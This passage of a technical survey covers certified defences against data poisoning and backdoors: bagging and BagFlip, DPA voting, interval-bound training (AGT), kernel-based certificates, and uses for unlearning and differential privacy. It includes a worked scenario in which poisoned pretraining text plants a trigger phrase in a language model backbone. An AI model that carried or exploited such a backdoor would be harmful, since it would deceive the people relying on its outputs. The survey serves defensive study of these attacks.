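| 0% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 24.2% |

Bagging fails abruptly once 0.69% of the training images are poisoned, because half of the bags then contain at least one poisoned image and even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. If the attacker can rewrite whole images, BagFlip's noise lowers accuracy and brings little benefit on MNIST. With 0.53% of the training images poisoned, bagging certifies 61.5% of test images and BagFlip certifies 39.2%.

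BagFlip also adds noise to the test input, so its certificates cover backdoor triggers. In telling 0s from 1s, it certified 96.5% of test images against a one-pixel trigger with 1.5% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a dataset for detecting malware, it could certify almost nothing against backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues write that plain bagging and DPA cannot defend against backdoors, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks that voting covers. The two claims concern different guarantees. With voting, a large enough vote margin on a triggered input guarantees that clean training data would have led to the same answer. This defeats the backdoor unless the trigger also fools cleanly trained models. BagFlip's certificate covers that case too, because it proves that the answer is the same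 with and without the trigger.

### The f-divergence framework of 2026

BagFlip's certificate was derived for one kind of noise and one kind of attacker. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a general method that works for many combinations of noise and attacker. It relies on f-divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another.

The method groups the possible bags by how many poisoned examples they contain. For each group, it bounds how far the attacker can shift the distribution of the noisy data, then averages these bounds, weighted by each group's probability. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the worst vote shares that the averaged bound allows.

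In the MNIST example with 300 poisoned images, suppose training adds Gaussian noise to each pixel, and the attacker can move each poisoned image by at most one standard deviation of that noise. A bag with s poisoned images then shifts the vote probabilities by at most 2Φ(√s/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 38 percentage points for one poisoned image and 52 for two. Averaging over the bags limits the shift to 16 points, compared with 39 for bagging alone. If the attacker can also add a trigger of the same size to the test input, the limit rises to 45 points. These figures use a single divergence, and the full method gets tighter limits by combining many.

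Rose and Oprea prove that their method gives exactly the same certificates as BagFlip, and as bagging when the attacker replaces examples. They also compare it with RAB, an earlier backdoor defence that adds noise to the whole training set without taking subsets. RAB's noise has to hide all the poisoned examples at once, while a bag usually contains only a few of them.

For telling 1s from 7s, with a distance limit of 1 for poisoned images and triggers, RAB could certify nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoning. The new method still certified over 45% of test images at 2%. That is a large improvement, but guessing between two classes would be right about 50% of the time. A distance of 1 is also small, equivalent to turning one black pixel white. For attacks without a trigger on all ten digits, raising the limit to 2 made the certificate almost the same as the one for unlimited changes.

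The method still trains 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reduces this computation by combining DPA with noise on the test input only. The developer trains the models once and can reuse them for any number of certificates. If 5 of 100 models are poisoned and the trigger's length is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the vote probabilities shift by at most about 14 percentage points. The poisoned models account for 5 of these, and the trigger's effect on the other models accounts for about 9. Researchers have also extended vote-based certificates to language generation.

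### What the direct comparisons show

In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with DPA on MNIST label flipping. DPA gave the stronger guarantee in every case they tested, but it used 3,000 models and, by their account, took about 20 hours. AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds for a linear classifier trained on images compressed to 32 numbers each. The compression is legitimate because the attacker could change only the labels.

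The comparison also included a smoothing method that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020. Without training an ensemble, it calculates how a linear classifier would vote if the labels were flipped at random. AGT certified more than this method only when the attacker could flip few labels.

Sosnin and colleagues took the curves for the two older methods from the 2020 papers rather than rerunning the methods. The comparison is therefore between a small linear model and an ensemble of larger networks with different features, which explains part of the difference in running time. The 20-hour figure also assumes that the models are trained one after another at 0.4 minutes each. Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model for the label-flipping variant, which comes to 8 hours on one GPU, not counting the time to learn the shared features. Several GPUs could train the models in parallel.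 AGT still needs far less computation, and DPA also has to store 3,000 models and run all of them for each prediction.

Voting has an even larger advantage on two-class problems. In classifying the digits 1 and 7, a specialised form of DPA reached 95.5% accuracy, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 training labels.

Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip and found that each works only under its own perturbation model. FullCert's attacker makes tiny changes to every feature of every example, while BagFlip's makes arbitrary changes to a few features of a few examples. The comparison figure shows FullCert's results on Two-Moons next to results on the digits 1 and 7 taken from the BagFlip paper, so it does not compare the two methods on the same task.

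Neither guarantee carries over to the other's attack. FullCert's limit on MNIST was a change of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and turning a black pixel white is a change of 1. If the attacker can change every example, every bag that BagFlip trains on is poisoned. BagFlip also requires features with a fixed set of values, such as black and white, and a tiny change can push a grey pixel from one value to the other.

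### Auditing a model or building one that is easier to certify

The strongest argument for AGT and FullCert is that they analyse an ordinary model. A developer who has already chosen a model and a training procedure can use them to bound how much poisoning could have affected that model. A certificate for a voting ensemble does not apply to it, because the ensemble is a different classifier and can make different predictions. Sosnin and colleagues also suggest using AGT to test how well other proposed defences work.

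Even a developer who chooses certification may have to change the training, because AGT often requires clipped gradients, large batches or few epochs. These changes make the model easier to certify but may make it less accurate, so the choice is often between two ways of changing the training.

Voting is the better choice when the attacker controls a limited number of examples and the developer can train many models. Its certificates do not loosen with depth or training time, which makes it practical for deep image classifiers. Its main weakness is that each model trains on only part of the data, which hurts performance on tasks that need many examples. DPA also does not account for the size of each change, so an attacker who slightly alters one example in every part could, in the worst case, control every vote. Bounds on the parameters can cover such an attacker, as in AGT's experiment on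 household electricity use.

Sosnin and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. DPA's formula assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, but a certificate for that model may prove that it takes more. The 2026 work on exact certification of ensembles uses this idea for label flips. Suppose again that six models vote for cat and four for dog, and that cat wins ties. The attacker has to change two votes, so DPA's formula certifies the prediction against only one label flip. If each of the six models provably keeps its vote until at least three of its training labels are flipped, the attacker needs six flips, and the prediction is safe against five.

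AGT's bounds could certify the individual models, but the parts of the data may be too small. Interval bounds were very loose on a training set of 128 points, and DPA's models on MNIST train on as few as 20 points. Fewer, larger parts would suit AGT better, but an attacker would then have to change fewer votes.

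## Fine-tuning on a frozen pretrained model

Parameter bounds loosen with every layer and every update, so they work best for small models that train briefly. Fine-tuning can meet both conditions even when the whole model is large. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model pretrained on a large general dataset and continues training it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Often the developer trains only the last layer and freezes the rest of the network, called the backbone, so that its parameters no longer change.

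### What freezing removes

The model can be written as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the backbone computes from the input x, and W is the weight matrix of the last layer. If the attacker has not touched x, then φ(x) is known and stays the same throughout training, however deep the backbone is, so the developer can compute it once and store it. Wicker and colleagues, for example, classify the sentiment of texts with a small model on features from GPT-2.

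The gradient for W on one example is gφ(x)ᵀ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Only W and g are intervals, and there are no ReLU slopes to bound. The remaining slack in the bounds comes from the loss derivative, from treating each weight separately, and from the subtraction rule. The output is linear in W, so the training problem is convex for the usual losses. With logistic loss and a small enough learning rate, the distance bound from stability theory therefore applies, with features in place of inputs.

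With squared error, one can even find the worst label poisoning exactly. For a model with a single output θ·φ(x), each update is

θ ← θ − (2α/b) Σ φ(xᵢ)(θ·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The labels yᵢ enter only through a term that the update adds to θ. After any number of updates, the score of a test input therefore has the form

score = c₀ + Σ cᵢyᵢ,

where the coefficients depend on the features, the starting weights and the training settings, but not on the labels. In the one-parameter example from the start, both coefficients were 0.375 for the test input 1. If the attacker can shift n labels by up to ν each, the score moves by at most ν times the sum of the n largest |cᵢ|, and some attack reaches that limit. Here n counts labels in the whole dataset, and finding the attack takes only a sort. Clipping the gradients breaks the formula, because the labels then affect which gradients get clipped.

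### Wrong labels, altered inputs and new examples

If the attacker changes only labels, the feature vectors stay constant. Bounded changes to the inputs are harder to handle, because the software must bound the backbone's output φ(x̃) for an altered input x̃. The backbone's weights are known, so this is the older problem of certifying a trained network. The interval for φ(x̃) is the same at every update, so it does not widen during training.

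The bound on a frozen backbone's output can be wide even before fine-tuning starts. Suppose a neuron in the first layer adds up 784 pixels with weights of size 0.05. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.02, the neuron's value can change by up to 0.78, and later layers may amplify the change. A developer can reduce this effect by pretraining the backbone to resist small changes to its input.

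We need no bound on the backbone when the attacker replaces examples, because clipping limits each new example's effect on the gradient to κ, whatever its features are.

All of this assumes that the attacker could not influence the backbone. Developers sometimes train the backbone on the same images that they later use, with labels, to train the last layer. If the attacker can alter those images, the backbone changes, and φ(x) is uncertain even for clean inputs. In this setup, the features can safely be treated as constants only if the attacker can change labels but not images.

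### The retinal-scan experiment

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on telling healthy retinal scans from diseased ones, using a dataset with one healthy class and three diseased classes. They left out the rarest disease class, drusen, and pretrained a small network with two convolutional layers on the other three classes, using a method that makes the network robust to small changes in the scans. They then added the drusen scans, which they assumed an attacker might have poisoned, and fine-tuned the end of the network on batches of 6,000 images, half of them drusen.

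The pretrained model's accuracy is a useful baseline. If the certified accuracy after tuning is higher, the developer has proved that tuning on the untrusted scans improves accuracy on the test set, whatever the attacker did within the limits. If it is lower, the tuned model may still be better, but the bounds cannot prove it.

| What the attacker can change | Where the certified accuracy falls below the pretrained model's |
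|---|---|
| Pixels only | About 500 scans per batch, with changes above 0.02 |
| Labels only | About 600 scans per batch |
| Both, without limit | Weaker guarantees than for pixels or labels alone |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five brightness steps in an 8-bit image. FullCert's limit on MNIST was 200 times smaller, but it covered changes to every training image and a model trained from scratch. In the fine-tuning experiment, most of each batch stayed clean, the backbone was robust, and training was short. The listed settings give about 33 updates if each pass covers the whole dataset. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and falls quickly.

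The 600 wrong labels make up 20% of the 3,000 drusen scans in a batch. An appendix to the same paper gives the share of new data per batch as 30%, which would make 600 a third of the new scans. The main text and the description of a separate mislabelling test both give 50%, so the 30% is probably an error or refers to another version of the experiment.

The paper is also unclear about how much of the network was tuned. It mentions "the dense layer" in one place and "final dense layers" in another. If the tuned part included both the 100-neuron layer and the output layer, the loss was not convex, so the distance bound for convex losses would not apply. AGT's bounds would still be valid.

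Freezing does not help against backdoors, because the trigger passes through the whole finished network. This experiment produced the weak backdoor result described earlier, in which a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50% even with clean training data.

### Wide networks behave as if their features were fixed

A very wide network behaves like a model with fixed features even when all of its layers train. Take a network with one input, w hidden neurons and no activation function:

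f(x) = (1/√w) Σ aₖbₖx.

The weights aₖ and bₖ start as random numbers of typical size 1. To raise the output for x = 1 by δ, training can move every aₖ by δbₖ/√w. With a million neurons and δ = 1, each aₖ moves by about 0.001. Together these changes raise the output by 1, but they barely change the gradient, whose entries are aₖx/√w and bₖx/√w. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model whose fixed features are the entries of its starting gradient.

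The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are under these features:

Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x, θ)·∇f(x′, θ)],

where E is the average over random starting parameters. For the example, Q(x, x′) = 2xx′. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel doesn't change during training, and the trained network makes the same predictions as a classical method that uses the kernel. With regularised hinge loss, this method is, as noted earlier, a support vector machine. Its score for a test input t is

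Σ αᵢyᵢQ(t, xᵢ).

How much each training label yᵢ contributes to the prediction depends on the similarity between its example and the test input, and on a weight αᵢ that lies between 0 and a regularisation constant C.

The mixed-integer program of Sabanayagam and colleagues treats the weights αᵢ as unknowns because they change when the attacker flips labels. Its answer is exact for the infinitely wide network, so it allows fair comparisons between architectures, whereas a loose certificate may be looser for one than for another. On a small social network of karate club members, a single flipped label cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. Replacing the network's ReLU with the identity function made it much more robust. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that most architectures reach a plateau at intermediate budgets, where further flips do little extra harm.

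The program handles at most 100 to 200 labelled examples. ScaLabelCert, the method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoids this limit through strong regularisation. The support vector machine's score for training example i is at most C Σⱼ|Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)|. If C is small enough that this bound is at most 1 for every example, no example can lie beyond the margin, whatever the labels are. Every αᵢ then equals C, and the score for t is proportional to the sum of yᵢQ(t, xᵢ).

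The worst attack is then easy to find. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3 to the score, for a total of 2.0. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution. The best single flip lowers the score to 0.2, and the best two lower it to −1.0, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two. For two classes, sorting the contributions gives the exact answer, and a similar greedy method works for more classes.

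On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert gave non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, using features from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi's vote of 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips. ScaLabelCert also certified more than AGT did at every clipping threshold tried. AGT bounded a linear layer trained for two epochs on the same features. The two methods used different classifiers, so the gap reflects the classifiers as well as the bounds.

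Combining the two approaches also worked. With kernel regression, the counterpart for squared error, the median number of flips tolerated among correctly classified images was 219 for a vote of only 10 models, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. Using AGT to certify the individual models in small ensembles of linear classifiers on SimCLR features gave substantially better guarantees than assuming that one flip can change any model's vote.

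The small C may reduce accuracy. The ScaLabelCert paper reports that accuracy remains competitive, but *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, which shares two authors with it, lists the loss of clean accuracy as a drawback.

### Exact only for infinite width

The kernel certificates hold only approximately for a finite network. If the network's narrowest layer has width w, its output differs from the kernel method's by at most an amount proportional to ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Widening every layer from 1,000 to a million neurons shrinks this bound only about 16-fold. A developer would need the constant of proportionality to know whether a test input's score is far enough from 0. The kernel method also describes training that has reached its optimum, whereas fine-tuning often stops after a few epochs.

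ScaLabelCert's CIFAR-10 network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so, as in the example with aₖ and bₖ, its kernel is essentially the inner product of the SimCLR features. The certified classifier adds up a test image's similarity to the training images of each class and picks the class with the highest total. A developer can deploy this classifier directly, and the certificate is then exact without any assumption about width.

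When the attacker alters inputs instead of labels, the kernel becomes uncertain. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, bound each entry of the kernel and use these bounds in a mixed-integer program. They also widen the bounds on entries that involve the test input to cover backdoors. Their method treats the kernel's entries as independent, so it is sound but incomplete even at infinite width.

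The certificate was tested on Cora-ML, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, with ten labelled papers in each of two classes. It gave non-trivial guarantees even when the attacker could slightly alter all 20 labelled papers. Neural networks that used the citations did better than one that ignored them. A simulated attack showed that the bounds were tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

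Each paper's features are 384 numbers that a language model computed from its abstract. By a rough calculation, changing every entry of two feature vectors by up to 0.01 can shift their inner product by 0.43, if both vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 384 entries. That shift is large compared with the maximum inner product of 1, which helps explain the looseness. The calculation starts from the language model's output, so it does not show how much an attacker would have to rewrite an abstract to change the features by that amount.

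Computation also limits the method, because the program has (m + 1)² + 5m variables for m labelled examples. That is 541 variables for 20 papers but about 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

In their 2026 work on graphs, some of the same researchers returned to voting. Labels are scarce in graph datasets, so splitting them among the models leaves each with very few. On Cora-ML, a vote of 80 models was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single network. The researchers had each model guess extra labels from its own labels and the citation links, then train on the guesses. This typically raised the vote's accuracy to 70–80%. A poisoned label still affects only one model, because the models do not share their guesses.

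### Tuning more than the last layer

Sosnin and colleagues also tuned PilotNet, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They pretrained it on five driving videos, froze its convolutional layers, and tuned its fully connected layers, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons, on a sixth video with difficult lighting. The attacker could shift some of the recorded steering angles by up to ν. In one illustration, the attacker could shift 300 angles per batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01 each. Tuning improved the predictions on the new video. The bounds on the squared error loosened as the attacker could alter more angles, at a rate that depended strongly on ν.

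This shows that AGT can handle several trained layers, but under favourable conditions. The attacker could not change the images, so the features entering the first trained layer were known exactly. The listed settings, two passes over 31,573 images, also give only six to eight updates.

Large language models are harder to fit into this scheme. Developers often fine-tune them with adapters, small trainable parts inserted into a frozen network. LoRA, a common kind, replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of width 16, training changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

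This saving does not carry over to the bounds, because uncertainty in B makes all 16.8 million entries of W₀ + BA uncertain. Developers usually put adapters in many layers, so the features become uncertain from the first adapter onwards, and the intervals have to pass through the rest of the network.

The product BA also makes the loss non-convex, so the convex distance bound doesn't apply. For example, if each matrix is a single number and the loss is (ba − 1)², the loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. LoRA normally starts with B = 0, which makes the gradient for A zero at the first update, so only B changes. From the second update on, the software has to multiply two uncertain matrices. The simple case applies only if the developer freezes A and puts a single adapter in the last layer, where the output is linear in B. None of the experiments described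 here used adapters.

### A backbone that was already poisoned

Sosnin and colleagues point out that both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data may be untrustworthy, but their fine-tuning experiments cover only attacks on the fine-tuning data. AGT's box starts as a single point, the pretrained parameters, so the certificate compares only models that share the same backbone and doesn't cover attacks on pretraining.

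Suppose a company trains a last layer on a frozen language model to detect abusive messages. An attacker has poisoned the language model's pretraining text so that any message containing a certain phrase gets the features of a harmless greeting. If the certificate proves that every reachable last layer accepts the greeting, it also proves that every reachable last layer accepts an abusive message containing the phrase. The certificate is valid, because clean fine-tuning data would have led to the same answer, but it guarantees that the backdoor works.

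Such attacks are realistic, because the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean post-training, which changes far more of a model than tuning only its last layer does.

Bounds on the test input offer partial protection. If the software considers every message the attacker could make by adding the phrase, its intervals include the features of the greeting, so it withholds the certificate. This works wherever the backdoor came from, but only if the analyst's set of possible triggers includes the right one.

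AGT could also start from a box instead of a point, with the box wide enough to contain any weights an attacker could have produced during pretraining. Computing that box would require bounding the pretraining run. The frozen weights would then be intervals too, so the features of clean inputs would no longer be constants.

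## Unlearning, private prediction and biased data

Calculating a parameter box does not require an attacker, because the data may differ for any reason. For example, a person may ask a company to delete their records, a hospital may want to hide whether a patient's record was in the training data, or the records may contain a systematic error. Each case needs its own perturbation model and therefore its own box, but the calculation is almost the same.

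### Whether a prediction would survive deletion

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence with less computation than retraining.

Exact unlearning requires the resulting model to be identical to one retrained without the deleted data. Approximate unlearning only requires that, for any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearning procedure produces one of them is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. Here and in the discussion of privacy below, ε measures how far two probabilities may differ, not how far an attacker may move an input.

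AGT offers a third kind of guarantee. While training the model, the developer computes a box that contains all the parameters training could reach if up to n examples were removed. If every model in the box gives an input the same label, removing up to n examples and retraining would not change that label.

| Guarantee | What must match the retrained model | What happens to the parameters |
|---|---|---|
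| Exact unlearning | The whole model | Retraining replaces them |
| Approximate unlearning | The probabilities of the possible models, within a factor of e^ε | The procedure adjusts them, often with added noise |
| Certified stability under removal | The predicted label for one input | Nothing |

The last row means that a stability certificate does not erase any data from the model. The one-parameter model θx, trained on the labels 2 and 4, ends at θ = 2.25. Without the second example it would end at 1.5, and without the first at 3. Suppose a lender approves an applicant with input 1 if the score exceeds 0.5. AGT bounds the parameter within [1, 3.5] when one example is removed, so the approval is certified. But if the second example is deleted, the stored parameter is still 2.25, which is 0.375 times the sum of the two labels. Anyone who knows this parameter, the training settings and the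 first label can work out that the deleted label was 4.

As with poisoning, the guarantee holds only for a fixed seed and data order, so a company that reshuffles its data before retraining may get a different label for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is neither exact nor approximate unlearning. They suggest using it to keep a system running while deletion requests accumulate. SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, trains each model in an ensemble on a separate part of the data. When a request arrives, the developer takes the affected model offline and partly retrains it. An attacker could take the whole ensemble offline by sending many requests at once. If there are 20 models and each request affects one at random, this takes about 72 requests on average. If each model could stay online through 50 deletions, the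 attacker would need at least 1,020.

Sosnin and colleagues go too far when they write that such a system may remain online "with no risk to user data privacy" if every query has a certificate. Inputs near the decision boundary will not get certificates, so the developer needs another way to answer them. The certificate covers only the label, so a system that also reports its confidence could still reveal something about the deleted records. Those records also influence which queries get a certificate, because the software computed the box from the full dataset.

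When Wicker and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on retinal scans, the tighter bounds for removal let them certify predictions for up to five times as many removals as replacements. The ratio was about two for a classifier of film reviews.

Network depth was a larger obstacle. On about 5.5 million credit-card records, Wicker and colleagues looked for the smallest batch size that certified at least 95% of test inputs with n = 50. Four-layer networks needed batches of more than a million records, so one pass through the data takes about five updates. The researchers disregarded the effect on accuracy.

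### Differential privacy and the noise it requires

A model can reveal its training data through its predictions alone. Meta AI's *Private prediction methods* (2020) gives the example of a hotel recommendation system from which a user could, in theory, extract another person's reservation.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by making the system's answers random. Let R(D) be the randomised answer of a system trained on dataset D. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of answers,

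P(R(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. At ε = 2, replacing one person's record can then make an answer at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so the answer is weak evidence about that person. Smaller values of ε give more privacy.

Private prediction trains a model in the ordinary way and adds noise to each answer. For a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, the system adds a random number z to the predicted class and reports 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. The standard method scales the noise to the global sensitivity, the largest change in the output between any two datasets that differ in one example. For this classifier it is 1, because on some dataset replacing one example flips the prediction. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε then gives pure differential privacy. At ε = 2 the scale is 0.5, and the system reports the class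 the model did not predict 18% of the time, even for inputs whose prediction no single replacement could change.

A system can reveal information about its dataset if it omits noise whenever a certificate shows that no single replacement changes the prediction, even though noise seems unnecessary in that case. Suppose the prediction is certified on D, so the system adds no noise and always answers 0. On a neighbouring dataset D′ the certificate fails, so the system adds noise and sometimes answers 1. An answer of 1 then proves that the data were not D.

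Smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007, solves this problem by making the noise change gradually from one dataset to the next. Let Aᵏ be the largest change that one replacement can cause, starting from any dataset within k replacements of D. The smooth sensitivity is

the maximum over k of e^(−βk) · Aᵏ.

Smooth sensitivity gives less weight to fragile datasets that are farther from D. Moving from D to a neighbouring dataset changes each of these distances by at most one, so the smooth sensitivity changes by at most a factor of e^β.

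### From a certificate to a noise level

Computing Aᵏ exactly would mean examining an enormous number of datasets, but a stability certificate bounds it. Suppose AGT proves that the prediction stays the same under up to n′ replacements. Take any dataset at most n′ − 1 replacements from D. One further replacement leaves it within n′, where the prediction is still the same, so Aᵏ = 0 for every k below n′. From n′ onwards, Aᵏ is at most 1. The largest remaining term is the one at k = n′, so

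smooth sensitivity ≤ e^(−βn′).

Adding Cauchy noise with scale 6/ε times this bound on the smooth sensitivity gives pure differential privacy, provided that β is at most ε/6. With ε = 2 and β = 1/3, a certificate for n′ = 15 bounds the smooth sensitivity by e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067. The noise scale is then 6 × 0.0067 / 2 ≈ 0.02, about 25 times smaller than the Laplace scale of 0.5.

The advantage in accuracy is smaller than the ratio of scales suggests, because a Cauchy distribution produces extreme values much more often than a Laplace distribution. About 6% of Cauchy draws are more than ten times the scale in magnitude, compared with 0.005% of Laplace draws. The table shows how often the system reports the wrong class at ε = 2.

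| Noise | Scale | Chance of changing the class |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, from global sensitivity | 0.5 | 18.4% |
| Cauchy, without a certificate | 3 | 44.7% |
| Cauchy, n′ = 7 | 0.29 | 16.8% |
| Cauchy, n′ = 15 | 0.02 | 1.3% |

Without a certificate, the Cauchy method is little better than random guessing, and it needs n′ of at least 7 to beat Laplace noise. Stronger privacy requires much larger certificates because β shrinks with ε. At ε = 0.2, the certificate must cover 67 replacements. Switching to Laplace noise for queries with weak certificates would need its own privacy proof, because that choice would depend on the private data.

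For two classes, randomised response is a better alternative than Laplace noise. It reports the true prediction with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other class otherwise, and it is also purely private. At ε = 2 it changes the class only 11.9% of the time, so the certificate has to cover at least 9 replacements to do better.

To find n′, the developer runs AGT several times with different budgets and looks up the largest budget at which the query is certified. Wicker and colleagues found that about ten runs gave most of the benefit. They recommend spacing the budgets closely at the low end, where each additional replacement lowers the bound most.

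### Experiments on three tasks

Wicker and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on three binary classification tasks. The first used 3,000 synthetic points from two round clusters and a network with 512 hidden neurons. Near the decision boundary, the bound on smooth sensitivity stayed close to the global sensitivity of 1. It fell exponentially with distance from the boundary, so most test predictions needed much less noise. Certificates were stronger when the clusters were well separated than when they overlapped.

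The second task was fine-tuning on retinal scans, much as in the earlier poisoning experiment. The researchers treated the pretraining scans as public and the 7,754 drusen scans as private, and used batches of 5,000. Accuracy on drusen scans after tuning ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on the clipping threshold. Lower thresholds reduced accuracy but allowed more certificates, and for small budgets well over 90% of test inputs had a certificate. With a threshold of 1, smooth-sensitivity noise kept accuracy high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than global-sensitivity noise allowed.

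For the third task, GPT-2 turned each of 40,000 film reviews into a vector of 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It trained for 50 epochs in batches of 20,000, or about 100 updates. Accuracy rose from chance to almost 80%, and some predictions had certificates for up to 50 replacements, though the certificates weakened as training went on. Computing the bounds increased the time for a run from 25 seconds to 55.

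Across the three tasks, the certificates kept accuracy close to that of the noise-free model at privacy budgets up to about ten times smaller than global sensitivity required. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the 2024 version of the paper has 2β in the smooth-sensitivity formula where the later papers have β. If the experiments used the earlier formula, they added too little noise for the stated ε, and the real advantage is smaller. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used for fine-tuning, so GPT-2 could still leak its pretraining text.

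Sosnin and colleagues later tested the bounds on 3,000 half-circle points at ε = 2, with budgets from 1 to 15. They write that the smooth sensitivity can be "several orders of magnitude" below the global value. With β at most 1/3, a budget of 15 can lower the bound by a factor of at most 148, about two orders of magnitude. Replacing plain intervals with an optimisation solver gave tighter bounds.

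### Private training and ensembles

The usual alternative is private training. Its standard method, DP-SGD, clips each per-sample gradient and adds noise to every update. The finished model can then answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy, whereas private prediction loses some privacy with every answer. By simple addition, 100 answers at ε = 2 can bring the total ε to 200, which guarantees almost nothing, although more careful accounting can lower the total. Earlier work by Laurens van der Maaten and Awni Hannun found that private training usually gives better accuracy for the same privacy.

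Ensembles for private prediction work like the voting defences against poisoning. PATE, the best-known one, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and adds noise to their vote counts. One person's record affects only one teacher, so the noise can hide that record's effect without overturning a large majority. To avoid losing more privacy with every query, the developer can train a "student" model on the noisy votes for public examples and release only the student.

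The three experiments on blobs, scans and reviews compared noise levels for a single model, so they do not show whether certificates beat either alternative. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) made such comparisons in new settings in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*. They first extended private prediction to models that output a number, such as a house price. For these models, the certificate gives an interval of outputs, and its width limits how much one replacement can change the prediction. The noise level is therefore finite even if no limit on the output is known in advance, when global sensitivity can be infinite. On a toy regression task and on California house prices, the method beat PATE by several orders of magnitude. This setting favours certificates, since PATE relies on a global limit on the output.

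Training on a secret random subset strengthens the guarantee. If the developer draws a tenth of the records, trains once on them and answers with ε = 2, the guarantee for the full dataset is ln(1 + 0.1 × (e² − 1)) ≈ 0.49. But the model learns from only a tenth of the data.

A second method, Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS), uses AGT's boxes for private training. AGS trains for several updates and computes boxes for a range of replacement budgets. It uses these boxes to bound the smooth sensitivity of the whole parameter vector, then adds noise to the parameters. Because the noisy parameters are already private, AGS shrinks every box to that single point and continues training from there. This reset stops the boxes from widening without limit, but each reset uses up part of the privacy budget.

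On MNIST and film reviews, AGS significantly outperformed DP-SGD at small values of ε when both used the same batch size, learning rate and other settings. Settings that suit AGS may not suit DP-SGD, so the comparison does not show that AGS beats a well-tuned DP-SGD run. Ghitu and Wicker also say that their bounds apply to fewer kinds of model.

Model size is one reason for this limit. For Cauchy noise on p parameters, β can be at most ε/(6p). With 1,000 parameters and ε = 2, β is at most 1/3,000, so the box for 1,000 replacements still counts for at least 72% of its full width. The noise depends mostly on the widest boxes, so the stability of the actual dataset does little to reduce it. The sensitivity is also the sum of the widths of all the parameter intervals, so it grows with the number of parameters.

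### Systematic errors in the data

Biased data differ from poisoned data in that their errors follow a pattern. An employer may have underpaid one group of workers, or a sensor may read too high but never too low. An analyst who knows the pattern can rule out many of the altered datasets that an attacker could produce, which shrinks the set of parameters that gradient descent can reach.

In the one-parameter example, an attacker who can shift one label by up to 1 in either direction can move θ anywhere between 1.875 and 2.625. If instead the first label may be too low by up to 1 and the second is reliable, θ lies between 2.25 and 2.625. This range is half as wide, and correcting the error can only raise the model's output.

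MIBP-Cert, the solver-based method of Lorenz and colleagues, accepts such patterns as constraints. These can be linear, bilinear or logical conditions that link the original and altered data, and they can include extra unknowns shared by many examples. Let x and y be the recorded feature and label of an example, let x′ and y′ be possible correct values, and let g be 1 for members of the affected group and 0 for everyone else.

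| Error in the records | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A feature may be too low, by at most c | x ≤ x′ ≤ x + c |
| Only the group's labels (0 or 1) may be wrong | y′ = y if g = 0 |
| The group may include people wrongly labelled 0, but nobody wrongly labelled 1 | y ≤ y′ ≤ y + g |
| Everyone in the group has a label that is too low by the same unknown amount s | y′ = y + s·g, with 0 ≤ s ≤ c |

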